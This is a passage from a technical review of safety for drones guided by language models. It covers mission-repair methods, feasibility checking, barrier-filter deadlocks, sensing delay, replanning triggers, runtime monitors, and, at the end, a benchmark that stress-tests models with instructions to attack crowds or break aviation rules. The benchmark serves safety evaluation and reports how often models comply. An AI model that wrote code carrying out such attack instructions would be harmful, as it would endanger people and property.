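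For each conflicting requirement, the language model then chooses whether to relax the place or the time. It receives the original instruction, the formula and a description of the conflict, but it doesn't decide how far to relax the requirement. The optimiser adds slack of the chosen kind, with a penalty for using it, and the amount used determines the new region or deadline. The software then writes a new formula without slack and solves the problem again. The model never has the option to relax obstacles or no-fly zones. In the example, the model chose time, and the deadline moved from 20 to 30 seconds.

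This division of work is sensible because a solver can't determine whether the operator cares more about the place or the deadline, while the instruction may make it obvious. If the model chooses badly, the operator gets a less useful mission, but the safety constraints don't change.

The evidence for the repair step is thin. Ping and colleagues show only this repair and don't report how often the model's choice matches what the operator would have wanted. As with slack in a filter, a penalty that is too weak may also let the optimiser relax the deadline more than necessary. In a real flight, a DJI Matrice 300 searched three areas within 60 seconds and avoided five no-fly zones, but that mission needed no repair.

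The simulated planner also checks its constraints only once per second. At 5 m/s the drone covers 5 metres between checks, so a plan could satisfy every constraint yet cut through the corner of a building, and the filter still has to check the flight itself.

### A repair that shortens the task

Malik (2026), in *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair*, gives an example of a plan that cannot be carried out. A robot has to reach a region within 2 seconds and then stay there for 8 seconds. It has 7 metres to cover along one axis and a top speed of 2 m/s, so even at full acceleration it needs 3.75 seconds. Extending the deadline by 1.75 seconds would make the plan feasible.

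Malik applied the older repair method on which Ping and colleagues base their diagnosis of conflicts, using time steps of 0.2 seconds. The method returned a formula that let the robot arrive later but also cut the required stay from 8 seconds to 6.2. The planned path violated even this weaker formula because it left the region by 5 millimetres between two time steps. An error of 5 millimetres rarely matters, but the shorter stay would matter if the robot had to remain there for a camera to finish a scan.

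Malik's own method avoids time steps. It derives a condition on the robot's starting state that guarantees the mission can succeed, and if the condition isn't met, it searches for a later deadline. In the example, it kept the full 8 seconds and took 0.23 milliseconds, compared with about a second for the older method, but it extended the deadline by 14.6 seconds, far more than the robot needed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a mission may still be possible when the condition isn't met.

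The method first looks for a permitted deadline that works, and shortens an "always" requirement only if it finds none. That order protects the length of a stay, but the method could still shorten a safety requirement such as "always avoid the building". The engineer therefore has to leave safety requirements off the list of permitted edits.

### Checking the requirements one at a time

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) leaves the repair to the operator. Its software splits the language model's formula into parts joined by "and". For each part, it computes the set of starting states from which the vehicle can meet the requirement despite disturbances. If the actual starting state lies outside one of these sets, the software rejects the mission and passes the failed part to the language model, which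 explains the problem in plain language.

In the first test, Choi and colleagues asked three models to translate a mission and judge whether it was feasible. A simulated school bus had to visit three places within 30 minutes, starting at 8:30, but an obstacle and a school zone closed until 9:00 together cut off one of the places.

| Judge | Verdict on the impossible mission |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Feasible |
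| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Challenging but potentially feasible |
| Llama 4 | Challenging but potentially feasible |
| Reachability checker | Infeasible |

ChatGPT-4o correctly placed the destination outside the school zone but did not account for the zone blocking the way to it. Tests of three old models on one mission can't show how often current models make such mistakes. The checker has the advantage that engineers can verify the calculation behind its answer.

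The formulas had other faults that a feasibility check isn't designed to find, so someone still has to compare each formula with the request. In ChatGPT-4o's explanation, the bus could cross a construction zone because work would start only the next day, but the formula banned the zone for the first 26 time steps. Llama 4's formula required the bus to visit the three places in a fixed order, although the instruction didn't specify one.

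Two further tests used a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, with motion-capture cameras tracking its position. In the first, the drone had to reach two goals within 30 seconds, stay inside permitted areas and keep out of each of two zones until it had reached the corresponding goal. The checker accepted the mission, and the drone flew it. Choi and colleagues then changed the formula to require the drone to be in two separate areas at once. The checker identified exactly that part as impossible, and the model suggested visiting the areas separately or dropping one.

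Splitting the formula also cut planning time from 286 seconds to 41 for the 30-second mission. For the other Crazyflie mission, planning time fell from an average of 54 seconds to between 24 and 29, depending on how finely the software split the formula. Even the shorter times are too long for replanning in flight.

Some of the splits make the mission stricter. "Stay out of the zone until you reach the goal" becomes "stay out of the zone and reach the goal", so the checker may reject a feasible mission in which the drone has to cross the zone later. The checker may also accept an infeasible mission, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, because requirements that are feasible separately may conflict. Suppose a drone flies at 1 m/s and has to visit one point 15 metres to the east and another 15 metres to the west, both within 20 seconds. Each visit passes the check, but together they take 45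 seconds. The route planner would then find no route, and the operator would get no explanation. A minimal conflicting set would show that the drone cannot make both visits in time.

### A deadlock in front of a round obstacle

A mission can pass all these checks and still get stuck in flight, for example because the map lacked an obstacle that the filter's sensors detect. Suppose a drone at (−4, 0) must reach a goal at (4, 0), and a keep-out circle of radius 1 metre is centred on the origin. The drone can change its velocity instantly. The nominal command points straight at the goal, and its speed in metres per second is a quarter of the remaining distance in metres. The filter uses h = d − 1, where d is the distance from the origin, with α = 0.5 per second.

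The nominal command has no sideways part, and neither does the filter's correction, which points directly away from the circle. At the start, the filter reduces the speed from 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s, and this speed limit falls as the drone approaches the circle. After t seconds the drone is 3e^(−0.5t) metres from the circle, which is 2 centimetres after 10 seconds. It effectively stops at (−1, 0), although the nominal command there is still 1.25 m/s towards the goal.

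Now suppose a gust pushes the drone slightly to one side. Let θ be its angle around the circle, measured from (−1, 0). The filter removes only the part of the command that points into the circle, and the rest moves the drone along the edge at the rate

$$\dot\theta = \sin\theta .$$

The angle therefore grows by itself. A drone that is 1 centimetre off the line takes about 5.6 seconds to slide around the circle to θ = 104°, where it has a clear path to the goal and the filter stops intervening. The drone escapes because (−1, 0) is the point on the circle farthest from the goal, so sliding either way brings it closer.

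Retuning the filter doesn't remove the stopping point. *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (2024) proves that such points stay where they are when the engineer changes h or α but keeps the same safe set. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single bounded obstacle in the plane always creates at least one, even if the nominal controller would reach the goal from anywhere without the filter. Some are saddle points, like the one in the example, which a small push is enough to leave, and others are stable traps. If every stopping point is one or the other, there is exactly one more saddle point than traps.

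### Obstacles that trap the drone

If the circle is replaced with a U-shaped wall whose open side faces the drone, the drone flies in and stops at the back, at the spot closest to the goal. A push to either side now takes it farther from the goal, so the nominal command brings it back. To get out, the drone would have to fly away from the goal for a while, but the nominal command never points that way, and the filter makes only the smallest change that keeps the drone safe.

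A wide, flat wall across the route also traps the drone, even though it isn't concave, because the point on the wall directly opposite the goal is the closest to it. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) notes that non-convex obstacles make deadlock more likely, but that a single convex obstacle can cause it.

A better nominal controller sometimes removes the trap. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a controller for a simulated system with one circular obstacle got stuck from some starting points. After training with the filter in place, it reached the goal from every starting point tested. However, Mestres and colleagues constructed a non-convex obstacle that leaves a trap for any stabilising nominal controller. They also found a three-dimensional system that circles on the edge of an obstacle forever,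 so a monitor that checks only for zero speed can miss a deadlock.

Drones can block each other even without an obstacle, for example if two meet head-on and each stops for the other. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) specify how strongly each robot yields to the others and derive conditions under which no deadlock can occur. Where those conditions hold, no language model is needed to resolve deadlocks between the robots.

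### Safe until the battery is empty

A trapped drone keeps using energy. Suppose it can hover for 20 minutes and needs 4 minutes' worth of that energy to fly home. After 16 minutes it can no longer get back, although the barrier value h hasn't changed. Four minutes later it falls or makes a forced landing. The barrier's proof doesn't cover this, because the battery level isn't part of the state.

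In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested whether safety monitors detect this kind of problem. In a driving simulator, they injected faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or waste its fuel budget. Monitors that checked only driving safety each detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 40% to 48% of its missions. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish the mission, it completed 73%.

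The fallback activated in all 30 failed runs with this monitor, but it only slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which can't make up for a missed checkpoint. A drone hovering in front of a wall has the same problem and needs a new route.

### When to ask the model again

In *Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), language models free groups of stuck robots by choosing a leader and giving it waypoints. The harder problem for a drone in flight is deciding when to ask the model for help, because each request takes several seconds and may produce a worse plan.

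Johnsen and Levorato (2026), in *WayFinder*, ask only when progress stalls. If d_t is the distance to the goal at step t, progress over the last N steps is

$$\Delta\rho_t = d_{t-N} - \min_{t-N\le k\le t} d_k .$$

The system requests a new waypoint when the drone's progress toward the goal over a set time window falls below a threshold ε. In the deadlock example, with a 10-second window and a threshold of 0.5 metres, it would request one after 13.6 seconds. A necessary detour can also trigger a request, because the drone may have to move away from the goal for a while. A longer window makes these unnecessary requests less common but delays the response to a real deadlock.

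The model, one of three sizes of Gemma 3, receives a map of what the drone has seen, along with its path and the waypoints that have already failed. It returns one new waypoint, and a learned controller flies the drone there. Johnsen and Levorato tested this on 4,000 simulated routes in four environments. With the largest model and a complete map, the success rate rose from 45% to 71% in the hardest environment and from 85% to 96% in the environment where the controller had been trained.

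When the model had only the map that the drone had built itself, it rescued 57% of the flights that had failed without the model. The smallest model rescued 31%. Removing the map image made almost no difference, but removing the coordinates from the text reduced the rate to 12%. Removing only the list of failed waypoints reduced it to 48%, and the model sometimes suggested the same waypoint repeatedly.

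The requests also caused some failures. In the coastal environment, 7.9% of the flights that had succeeded without the largest model failed with it, compared with about 1% or less in the other three environments. The simulator stops the drone before any collision, so none of these results measure safety.

*Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of deciding when to ask the model, in 400 simulated flights. The model could choose only from a list of recovery skills, such as resuming the route, trying a local repair or holding position. Local software checked each choice before the drone acted on it. A flight succeeded if the drone ended within 1 metre of its goal without a collision, an altitude violation or a failure of the remote service.

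| When the system asks | Successes, easy scenarios | Successes, hard scenarios | Average requests per flight (easy, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0, 0 |
| Once per flight | 39 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 1, 1 |
| On a timer | 34 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 3, 3 |
| By hand-written rules | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| By a learned score | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 0.15, 1 |

Sending more requests to the model didn't help. The timer sent the most, and the remote service failed 15 times during its 80 flights. Under the hand-written rules, the drone sends a request when it has made no progress for 5 seconds or has failed three local repairs. After 10 seconds or five failed repairs, it waits for the answer. If it has made no progress for 15 seconds and can't reach the model, it holds position.

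The learned score estimates whether a request would bring enough extra progress over the next five steps to be worth making. A simple rule for stuck drones serves as a backup. In the hard scenarios, 38 of 40 flights succeeded with both, 25 with the score alone and 16 with the rule alone. The score is sensitive to its threshold. In a separate test, it triggered in 18 of 30 difficult episodes at a threshold of 0.997 and in none at 0.998.

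The difference between 38 and 39 successes is too small to be meaningful. The learned score's advantage is fewer requests in easy flights. The hand-written rules are the better choice for most drones because an engineer can read them and predict what they will do.

Park and colleagues also flew a Crazyflie into a dead end. The drone failed in all ten flights without the model and succeeded in all ten with the learned trigger, using one request per flight. The test shows that the recovery works on a real drone in one layout, but it doesn't compare the triggers.

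### A procedure with a limit

The procedure below puts these results together. The numbers are examples, and the safety filter stays on throughout.

1. Parse the reply. If the format is wrong, send the error back to the model at most twice, then refuse the mission.
2. Solve for a plan with every constraint included. If there is none, solve again without the drone's limits.
3. If there is still no plan, show the operator which requirements conflict. If only the drone's limits stand in the way, let the model propose a change from a list that the operator has approved.
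4. After any change, solve the whole problem again and compare the new mission with the original one.
5. In flight, if the drone makes less than 0.5 metres of progress in 10 seconds, switch to a verified fallback such as a hover.
6. Check the battery. If it can't cover another attempt, the flight home and a reserve, fly home now.
7. Otherwise, ask the model for a new plan and include the failed attempts. Check the reply as in steps 1 and 2, and reject it if it repeats a failed waypoint.
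8. After three failed attempts, fly home by a verified route, or land at an approved site if there is no such route.

Step 8 prevents endless replanning, but only if the software counts attempts correctly. Suppose the model sends the drone to the left of a wall, then to the right, then to the left again at a slightly different point. If the counter resets with every new plan, it never reaches three. It should reset only when the drone gets at least 0.5 metres closer to the goal than it was at the last reset (or at the start).

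This rule guarantees that the requests eventually stop. From 8 metres away, the counter can reset at most 16 times, which allows up to 51 requests. That is far too many for one flight, so the mission also needs limits on total requests and time. Park and colleagues gave each flight a request budget and a 360-second time limit.

Repeated repairs can also gradually weaken the mission. If each one cuts the required stay by the same proportion as in Malik's example, 8 seconds become 6.2, then 4.8, then 3.7. The solver confirms each time that the plan satisfies the current formula, and no single change looks large. The software should compare every repair with the original request and limit the total change, for example by requiring a stay of at least 7 seconds.

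The final report should also name any place the repaired plan dropped. If the operator asked for photographs of three rooftops and the drone took only two, the report should name the rooftop it skipped, even if the repaired mission succeeded.

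## Allowing for sensing errors and delay

A safety filter keeps the drone away from the obstacle positions recorded in its data. If an obstacle is missing from the data, or its recorded position is wrong or out of date, the drone can satisfy the barrier condition at every step and still hit it.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Workers had put the crane up between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning, and the first drone struck it at 9:49, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Amazon said its review had found no fault in the drones or their technology, as AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports. A barrier filter that relied on the previous day's map would also have failed to account for the crane, even if every part of the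 filter had worked as designed. These reports give no indication that the drones used a barrier filter.

### What delay and position error cost

In the one-obstacle example, the drone is 4 metres from the keep-out zone and can brake at a = 5 m/s². With perfect information, the braking barrier permits a closing speed s of 6.32 m/s. Now suppose that δ seconds pass between the sensor's measurement and the start of braking. The drone covers another sδ metres in that time, so it stops outside the zone only if

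$$\frac{s^2}{2a} + s\,\delta \;\le\; c ,$$

where c is the clearance. Solving for the speed gives

$$s \;\le\; -a\delta+\sqrt{a^2\delta^2+2ac} .$$

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the speed limit is −1 + √41 ≈ 5.40 m/s. If the measured position can also be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the true clearance may be only 3.5 metres, and the limit falls to −1 + √36 = 5.0 m/s. A quadrotor also needs 0.3 seconds to tilt, which raises the total delay to 0.5 seconds and lowers the limit to 3.9 m/s.

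An error in the measured speed also affects the stopping distance. If the filter estimates a closing speed of 5.0 m/s but the drone is closing at 5.3 m/s, the drone needs another 0.37 metres to stop.

*Aero-VPA* limits its drone's speed with a similar formula. Its fallback brakes smoothly instead of at full strength, so the braking distance is 3s²/(4a), 50% longer than at full strength. With 3.5 metres of clearance and a 0.2-second delay, that would lower the limit from 5.0 to 4.2 m/s. The paper proves that the drone stops in time if braking starts within an assumed reaction time. In the tested system, that time was at most 0.53 seconds. In simulation, however, the drone did not respond to a command for 0.24 seconds and then followed it with a lag of 0.5 seconds. This lag adds as much to the stopping distance as a delay of the same length. The paper acknowledges that its proof therefore does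 not cover the system it tested.

### The planner's delay and the filter's delay

The delay in the formula is the filter's delay. The planner's delay makes the plan out of date but does not change how quickly the drone can react to an obstacle. A planner that takes 5.67 seconds to answer therefore does not lower the 5.0 m/s limit, as long as the filter has its own sensors and runs on its own schedule.

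A plan computed from an earlier state has to be adjusted to the drone's current state. In *AeroDASH*, the model takes 0.67 seconds on average on the drone's own computer. In the simulated tests, each predicted trajectory covered 1.4 seconds, and the drone switched to it 0.7 seconds after the request, when half of it had expired. The software cuts off the expired half and reshapes the rest so that position, velocity and acceleration do not jump. If a trajectory arrives too late or breaks the limits on speed, acceleration or turning rate, the drone brakes to a hover. These checks do not cover obstacles, so the drone still needs a safety filter.

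*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) describes three ways for a ground robot to use a late answer. The robot can follow the answer unchanged if that is still feasible, switch to the current candidate path most like it, or treat it as a preference when choosing among current paths. Without a valid answer, the local planner continues alone and stops cautiously.

In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, the simulated drone slows down while it waits for the model's answer. If it passes the junction in the image before the answer arrives, it flies back to where it took the picture. The quality of the answers evidently mattered more than their speed in an arena with damaged markers, where a model that took 5.6 seconds to answer completed 78.6% of its missions and a much smaller one that took 0.7 seconds completed 16.7%.

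The separation no longer holds if the filter has to wait for the planner, and the planner's delay then becomes part of δ. This happens when the language model supplies the list of obstacles, as in the Arlington system, or when the planner and filter run in the same slow loop.

### Between two checks

A filter that checks its condition five times a second can fail between checks, even with perfect sensors. Suppose it uses the braking barrier with α = 5 per second, and the drone is 4 metres from the zone and closing at 5 m/s. The condition allows the drone to accelerate towards the zone at up to 2.67 m/s². If it does so for 0.2 seconds, it is closing at 5.53 m/s with 2.95 metres left. It can stop within that distance only from 5.43 m/s or less, so by the second check no command can keep it out of the zone.

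Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, deal with this by making the condition stricter at each check. In their simplest version, the extra margin is

$$\nu = \ell\,T\,\Delta ,$$

where T is the time between checks, Δ is the fastest rate at which the state can change, and ℓ measures how sharply the terms of the barrier condition vary with the state. Checking ten times as often cuts the margin to a tenth. Another version bounds the second derivative of h instead and needs at most half the margin. The size matters because too large a margin closes off safe routes. In simulations of a steered vehicle and a turning spacecraft, the smaller margins allowed missions that an older method could not complete.

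If a drone follows velocity commands instantly and flies straight at the obstacle at the highest permitted speed, h is multiplied by 1 − αT between checks, so it stays positive as long as α is below 1/T. At five checks a second, α must be less than 5.

A known, constant delay is easier to handle than an uncertain one. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) argues that engineers can usually measure the delay, and that designing for the measured value restricts the vehicle much less than guarding against every delay up to some maximum. The filter can use the commands already sent to predict where the drone will be when the next one takes effect, and apply the barrier there. At 5.4 m/s with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the predicted clearance is 2.92 metres, which is just enough for the drone to stop.

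### When the measurement error has a known bound

For position errors, the engineer can enlarge the keep-out zone, as in the example. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give a more general condition. The filter has only an estimate x̂ of the state, which differs from the true state by at most ε. It then enforces

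$$\nabla h(\hat x)\cdot\big(f(\hat x)+g(\hat x)u\big)-\epsilon\,\big(K_f+K_\alpha+K_g\|u\|\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(\hat x)\big),$$

where the three constants K limit how sharply the corresponding parts of the barrier condition change with the state. If h satisfies this stricter condition throughout the safe set, the true state stays in the set. Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway.

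The term with ‖u‖ is needed because an error in the state can also cause an error in the direction to the obstacle. A drone that appears to be passing an obstacle sideways may be closing on it, and this matters more the faster it flies. For h = d − D with α = 0.5 per second, D = 1 metre and an error of up to 0.5 metres, the condition lowers the permitted speed at an estimated clearance of 4 metres from 2 m/s to 1.17 m/s. Enlarging the zone by 0.5 metres instead would permit 1.75 m/s. That margin is enough for a drone flying straight at the obstacle's estimated position, but it doesn't account for the error in direction when a drone is flying past.

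The theorem's guarantee holds only if the true sensing error stays within ε. For a neural network that processes images, engineers cannot derive ε from a data sheet, so they estimate it from recorded examples. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, point out that the true error can far exceed this estimate on inputs unlike the training data. Their filter therefore enlarges the margin when a separate measure of the network's uncertainty rises. It multiplies that measure by the highest ratio of error to uncertainty found in the recorded examples. They tested the filter in simulation on a model car and a four-legged robot, and they describe its assurance as empirical.

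The weakness of an uncertainty score is that it can be low for an unfamiliar input. *Aero-VPA* gives this as the reason for its separate speed limit based on measured depth, since its prediction networks can make similar predictions for a scene that none of them has learned to handle.

### Objects the drone does not detect

All these margins enlarge the region around an estimated position. If the detector misses a cable, the filter has no position estimate for it and cannot calculate its h, so no value of ε compensates for the miss. The next section covers the separate problem of objects that the detector finds but mistakes for something else, such as a friendly drone.

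*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a barrier for an unknown number of objects. Its tracker spreads thousands of weighted points over the places where objects might be, and the total weight in any region is the expected number of objects there. To keep the probability of a violation below τ, the filter has to keep the expected number of objects in the dangerous region below ln(1/(1 − τ)). For τ = 5%, this limit is about 0.051 objects. Han and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a sonar-equipped underwater robot in a tank.

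This improves on a fixed list of obstacles, but the 5% is a probability based on the tracker's estimates. If the tracker assigns no probability to an unseen object's location, the condition still holds there and the robot can hit the object. The 5% limit also applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher.

A more cautious approach is to treat space as occupied until a sensor shows it is free. The drone must then always be able to stop within the space it has observed. Classical barrier filters assume h and its gradient are known everywhere, but a sensor with limited range can't provide this. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) therefore phases in each constraint smoothly as the obstacle comes within range. *Aero-VPA* limits the drone to 1 m/s when it flies in a direction the camera does not cover, or when too many depth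 readings are invalid. This cautious approach still fails if the sensor reports free space where there is a thin wire or a pane of glass.

Sensors can also lose an object for a moment. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), simulated cars on a highway failed to detect the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of these runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. In the drone example, an extra 0.6 seconds of delay would lower the speed limit from 5.0 to 3.1 m/s. A filter can avoid much of this by keeping an obstacle in memory after the sensor loses it. The latest version of *Aero-VPA* stores depth readings for 15 seconds.

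### Obstacles that move

The stopping formula also assumes that the obstacle stays where it is. Suppose that, in the example with 3.5 metres of true clearance, the obstacle is a person running towards the drone at 2 m/s. The person keeps moving while the drone reacts and brakes, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{2a}+s\,\delta+2\left(\delta+\frac{s}{a}\right)\le 3.5 ,$$

where s is now the drone's own speed. The limit falls from 5.0 to 3.3 m/s. When the drone stops, the person's keep-out zone has just reached it, so the drone also has to back away or dodge.

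Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, calculate how early a dodge must begin. If the drone and the obstacle have to stay R metres apart and are closing head-on at speed v, the drone needs to start at a distance of at least

$$d_{\text{crit}} = R+v\left(t_{\text{lat}}+\sqrt{\frac{2R}{a}}\right),$$

where t_lat is the time from first detection to the avoidance command, and the square root is the time needed to move R metres sideways. Their drone took 75 milliseconds to issue the command and about 0.33 seconds to move aside. With R = 0.8 metres and a closing speed of 14.6 m/s, the highest in their flights, it has to start dodging at least 6.7 metres away. The obstacle's speed also comes straight off the drone's own limit. With a detection range of 8 metres, these figures allow a closing speed of 17.8 m/s, so if the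 obstacle flies at 10 m/s, the drone may fly at no more than 7.8 m/s.

Using radar and a barrier controller, the drone avoided the thrown ball in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres. This is some of the best flight evidence for a barrier filter that relies on onboard sensors, although a ball does not steer and the drone faced only one at a time. The calculations also suggest that increasing detection range helps more than reducing camera delay. At a range of 2 metres, replacing a camera that takes 26 milliseconds with one that takes 7 raises the speed limit only from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s, while doubling the range would double the speed limit.

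If a filter treats a moving obstacle as fixed, its guarantee covers only the obstacle's last estimated position. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) state this limit for a robot arm's barrier filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. The filter updates the hazard's position every five control steps, about four times a second, and does not account for movement in between. In simulation, it reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 65.6% to 27.3%. Agarwal and Raghunathan present this reduction as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

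Where other aircraft may be hostile, the filter can be designed for their worst-case movement. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) bases its barrier on the shortest time in which another aircraft could reach the drone. In simulation, the method had as little as half the collision rate of a distance-based barrier, but collisions still occurred. The method depends on assumed limits to the other aircraft's speed and acceleration, and it uses a neural network to approximate the shortest time.

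### ASMA, a language-guided drone with a barrier

*ASMA* (Sanyal and Roy, 2024) adds a barrier to a drone that follows written directions, such as to pass the first traffic light, turn right at the stop sign and land in front of the petrol station. One network finds objects in the camera image, and another, CLIP, scores how well each object matches a landmark in the directions. The software connects the landmarks into a path, and a model predictive controller follows it while the barrier keeps the drone 2 metres from obstacles.

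The tests used eight instructions in two simulated environments, a small neighbourhood and a cluttered city. Pedestrians crossed the drone's path in both, and birds also crossed it in the neighbourhood.

| System | Success rate across the eight instructions |
|---|---|
| No barrier | 49% to 61% |
| Barrier with a simple controller | 87% to 92% |
| Barrier with model predictive control | 93% to 96% |
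| Barrier only, with perfect obstacle positions and a fixed target | 90% to 93% |

The improvement is large, but the abstract's "64%-67% increase" is relative. The average gain is about 35 percentage points with the simple controller and 40 with model predictive control. The averages in the results table give relative gains of 65% and 73%, so the second does not match the abstract. The comparison omits model predictive control without the barrier, so it does not show how much each contributes to the best system's performance.

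A run in these tests succeeds if the drone ends within 1 metre of the target. The other two measures are path length and final distance from the target, and none of the three counts collisions. A drone could therefore brush past a pedestrian on its way to the petrol station and still succeed, and stopping safely in front of a wall would count as a failure.

Sanyal and Roy state that the system guarantees safety if the barrier condition holds at every time step. Their equations impose the condition at every step, but the published algorithm applies it only where h is negative, inside the 2-metre margin. A barrier is supposed to slow the drone before it enters that margin. The algorithm works through the planned steps ahead, so it may apply the constraint before the drone reaches the margin, but it doesn't limit the approach speed at the steps where h is positive.

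If braking starts only at the edge of the margin, the drone has 2 metres in which to stop. The loop runs only five times a second to give the vision-language networks enough time, so the filter is delayed along with the planner. With braking of 5 m/s² and one 0.2-second cycle of delay, the drone could stop within 2 metres from at most 3.6 m/s. The margin may well prevent collisions in slow flight, but avoiding collisions does not mean the drone stays inside the safe set.

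The test for moving objects is also unsound. The software labels an object static if the centre of its box in the image has not moved since the last frame, and treats all other objects as moving, which gives them priority in collision avoidance. But an object on a steady collision course with the drone stays at the same point in the image and only grows larger, so it is labelled static. A parked car drifts across the image as the drone flies past, so it counts as moving. The depth camera may still detect the approaching object, but the software gives that object lower priority.

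The method also multiplies the gradient of the distance term by +1 or −1, depending on which side the obstacle is on. For obstacles on one side, the result is not the gradient of h, so the barrier theorem doesn't apply.

The barrier-only baseline failed in 7% to 10% of trials even though the simulator gave it perfect obstacle positions, so errors in locating obstacles cannot explain those failures. Without a collision count, it is unclear whether they were crashes, deadlocks or flights that ended slightly too far from the target.

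### A safety layer switched on and off

*JEPTERA* (Belva, Arief and Irfan, 2026) provides the comparison that ASMA lacks. Instead of a language model, its planner uses model predictive control with a learned predictor of the drone's motion, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The safety layer checks each planned path against a laser-scanned map and the predicted movement of obstacles, allowing for the drone's braking distance.

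They tested three planners with and without the layer, with ten simulated runs on each of three obstacle courses. A run counted as a success only if the drone landed at its goal without a collision, and every failure was a collision.

| Planner | Successes without the safety layer | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 22 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Learned predictor | 1 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
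| Both together | 22 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The layer is meant to make safety independent of the planner and, as hoped, it helped the worst planner most. But the drone still collided in 10 of the 90 runs with the layer on, so the layer did not achieve that independence. On one course, the combined planner's successes fell from ten to nine, although a difference of one run could easily be chance.

Planning took between 0.09 and 0.25 seconds on average. On the longest course, which was also the hardest, the combined planner flew at about 1.9 m/s, covering nearly half a metre during each planning cycle. Meanwhile, a separate guard checked the command in use. On that course, the layer raised the combined planner's successes from two to nine out of ten, and those of model predictive control alone from four to seven.

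## Deciding which hazards are constraints and who may change them

A drone can avoid every obstacle and still harm people or break the law. It might fly low over a crowd, enter restricted airspace near an airport or hover outside a bedroom window. A filter that only keeps the drone away from obstacles would allow all of these flights. Someone has to decide which other hazards become constraints, and in several recent systems the language model makes part of that decision.

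A collision filter rarely happens to enforce other rules. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) simulated a ground robot in houses and gardens with rules such as avoiding rugs or keeping 0.25 metres away from cars. An ordinary collision filter, which had no information about these rules, kept the robot out of forbidden areas in 25% of runs and never kept it the required distance from cars and chairs.

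### A benchmark for harmful and illegal flights

*Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024) presents an early benchmark covering four kinds of risk: injury to people, damage to objects such as cars, attacks on infrastructure such as transmission towers, and violations of US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. The benchmark has more than 400 instructions. Some ask for a deliberate attack, some would cause harm by accident, some break a rule, and the rest are ordinary flying tasks.

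For each instruction, the model under test either writes Python code for the drone or replies without code. One GPT-3.5 judge compares the code with the instruction. Another classifies replies without code as refusals on safety grounds or misunderstandings. The code then runs in the AirSim flight simulator, which shows whether the drone collides or breaks a rule.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Risky instructions that led to no collision | Illegal instructions that led to no violation | Replies without a code error |
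|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 94% | 14% | 31% | 99% |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 33% | 44% | 99% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 81% | 44% | 47% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 66% | 66% | 96% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 56% | 99% | 78% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 55% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19% | 99% | 91% | 66% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models that fly the drone best tend to be the least safe. The scores fit that pattern, but partly because a model that fails to fly the drone also avoids collisions. Llama 2 caused almost no collisions, but a third of its replies contained faulty code, and it scored only 33% on a separate measure of recognising and avoiding danger.

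The trade-off also shrank when the prompt included a few examples of safe replies. With them, GPT-3.5-turbo avoided collisions on 95% of the risky instructions instead of 14%, and still completed 94% of the ordinary tasks. But the examples, which include requests to attack a crowd and to fly at 120 mph, closely resemble the test instructions, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

Accidental harm was harder to prevent. One instruction is to take off, fly above the car and land. Nothing in it sounds dangerous, so the model has to infer that the drone would land on the car. The refusal rate for deliberate attacks rose from about 45% to over 85% with larger versions of CodeLlama, but on accidental harm the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions both stayed at around 42%.

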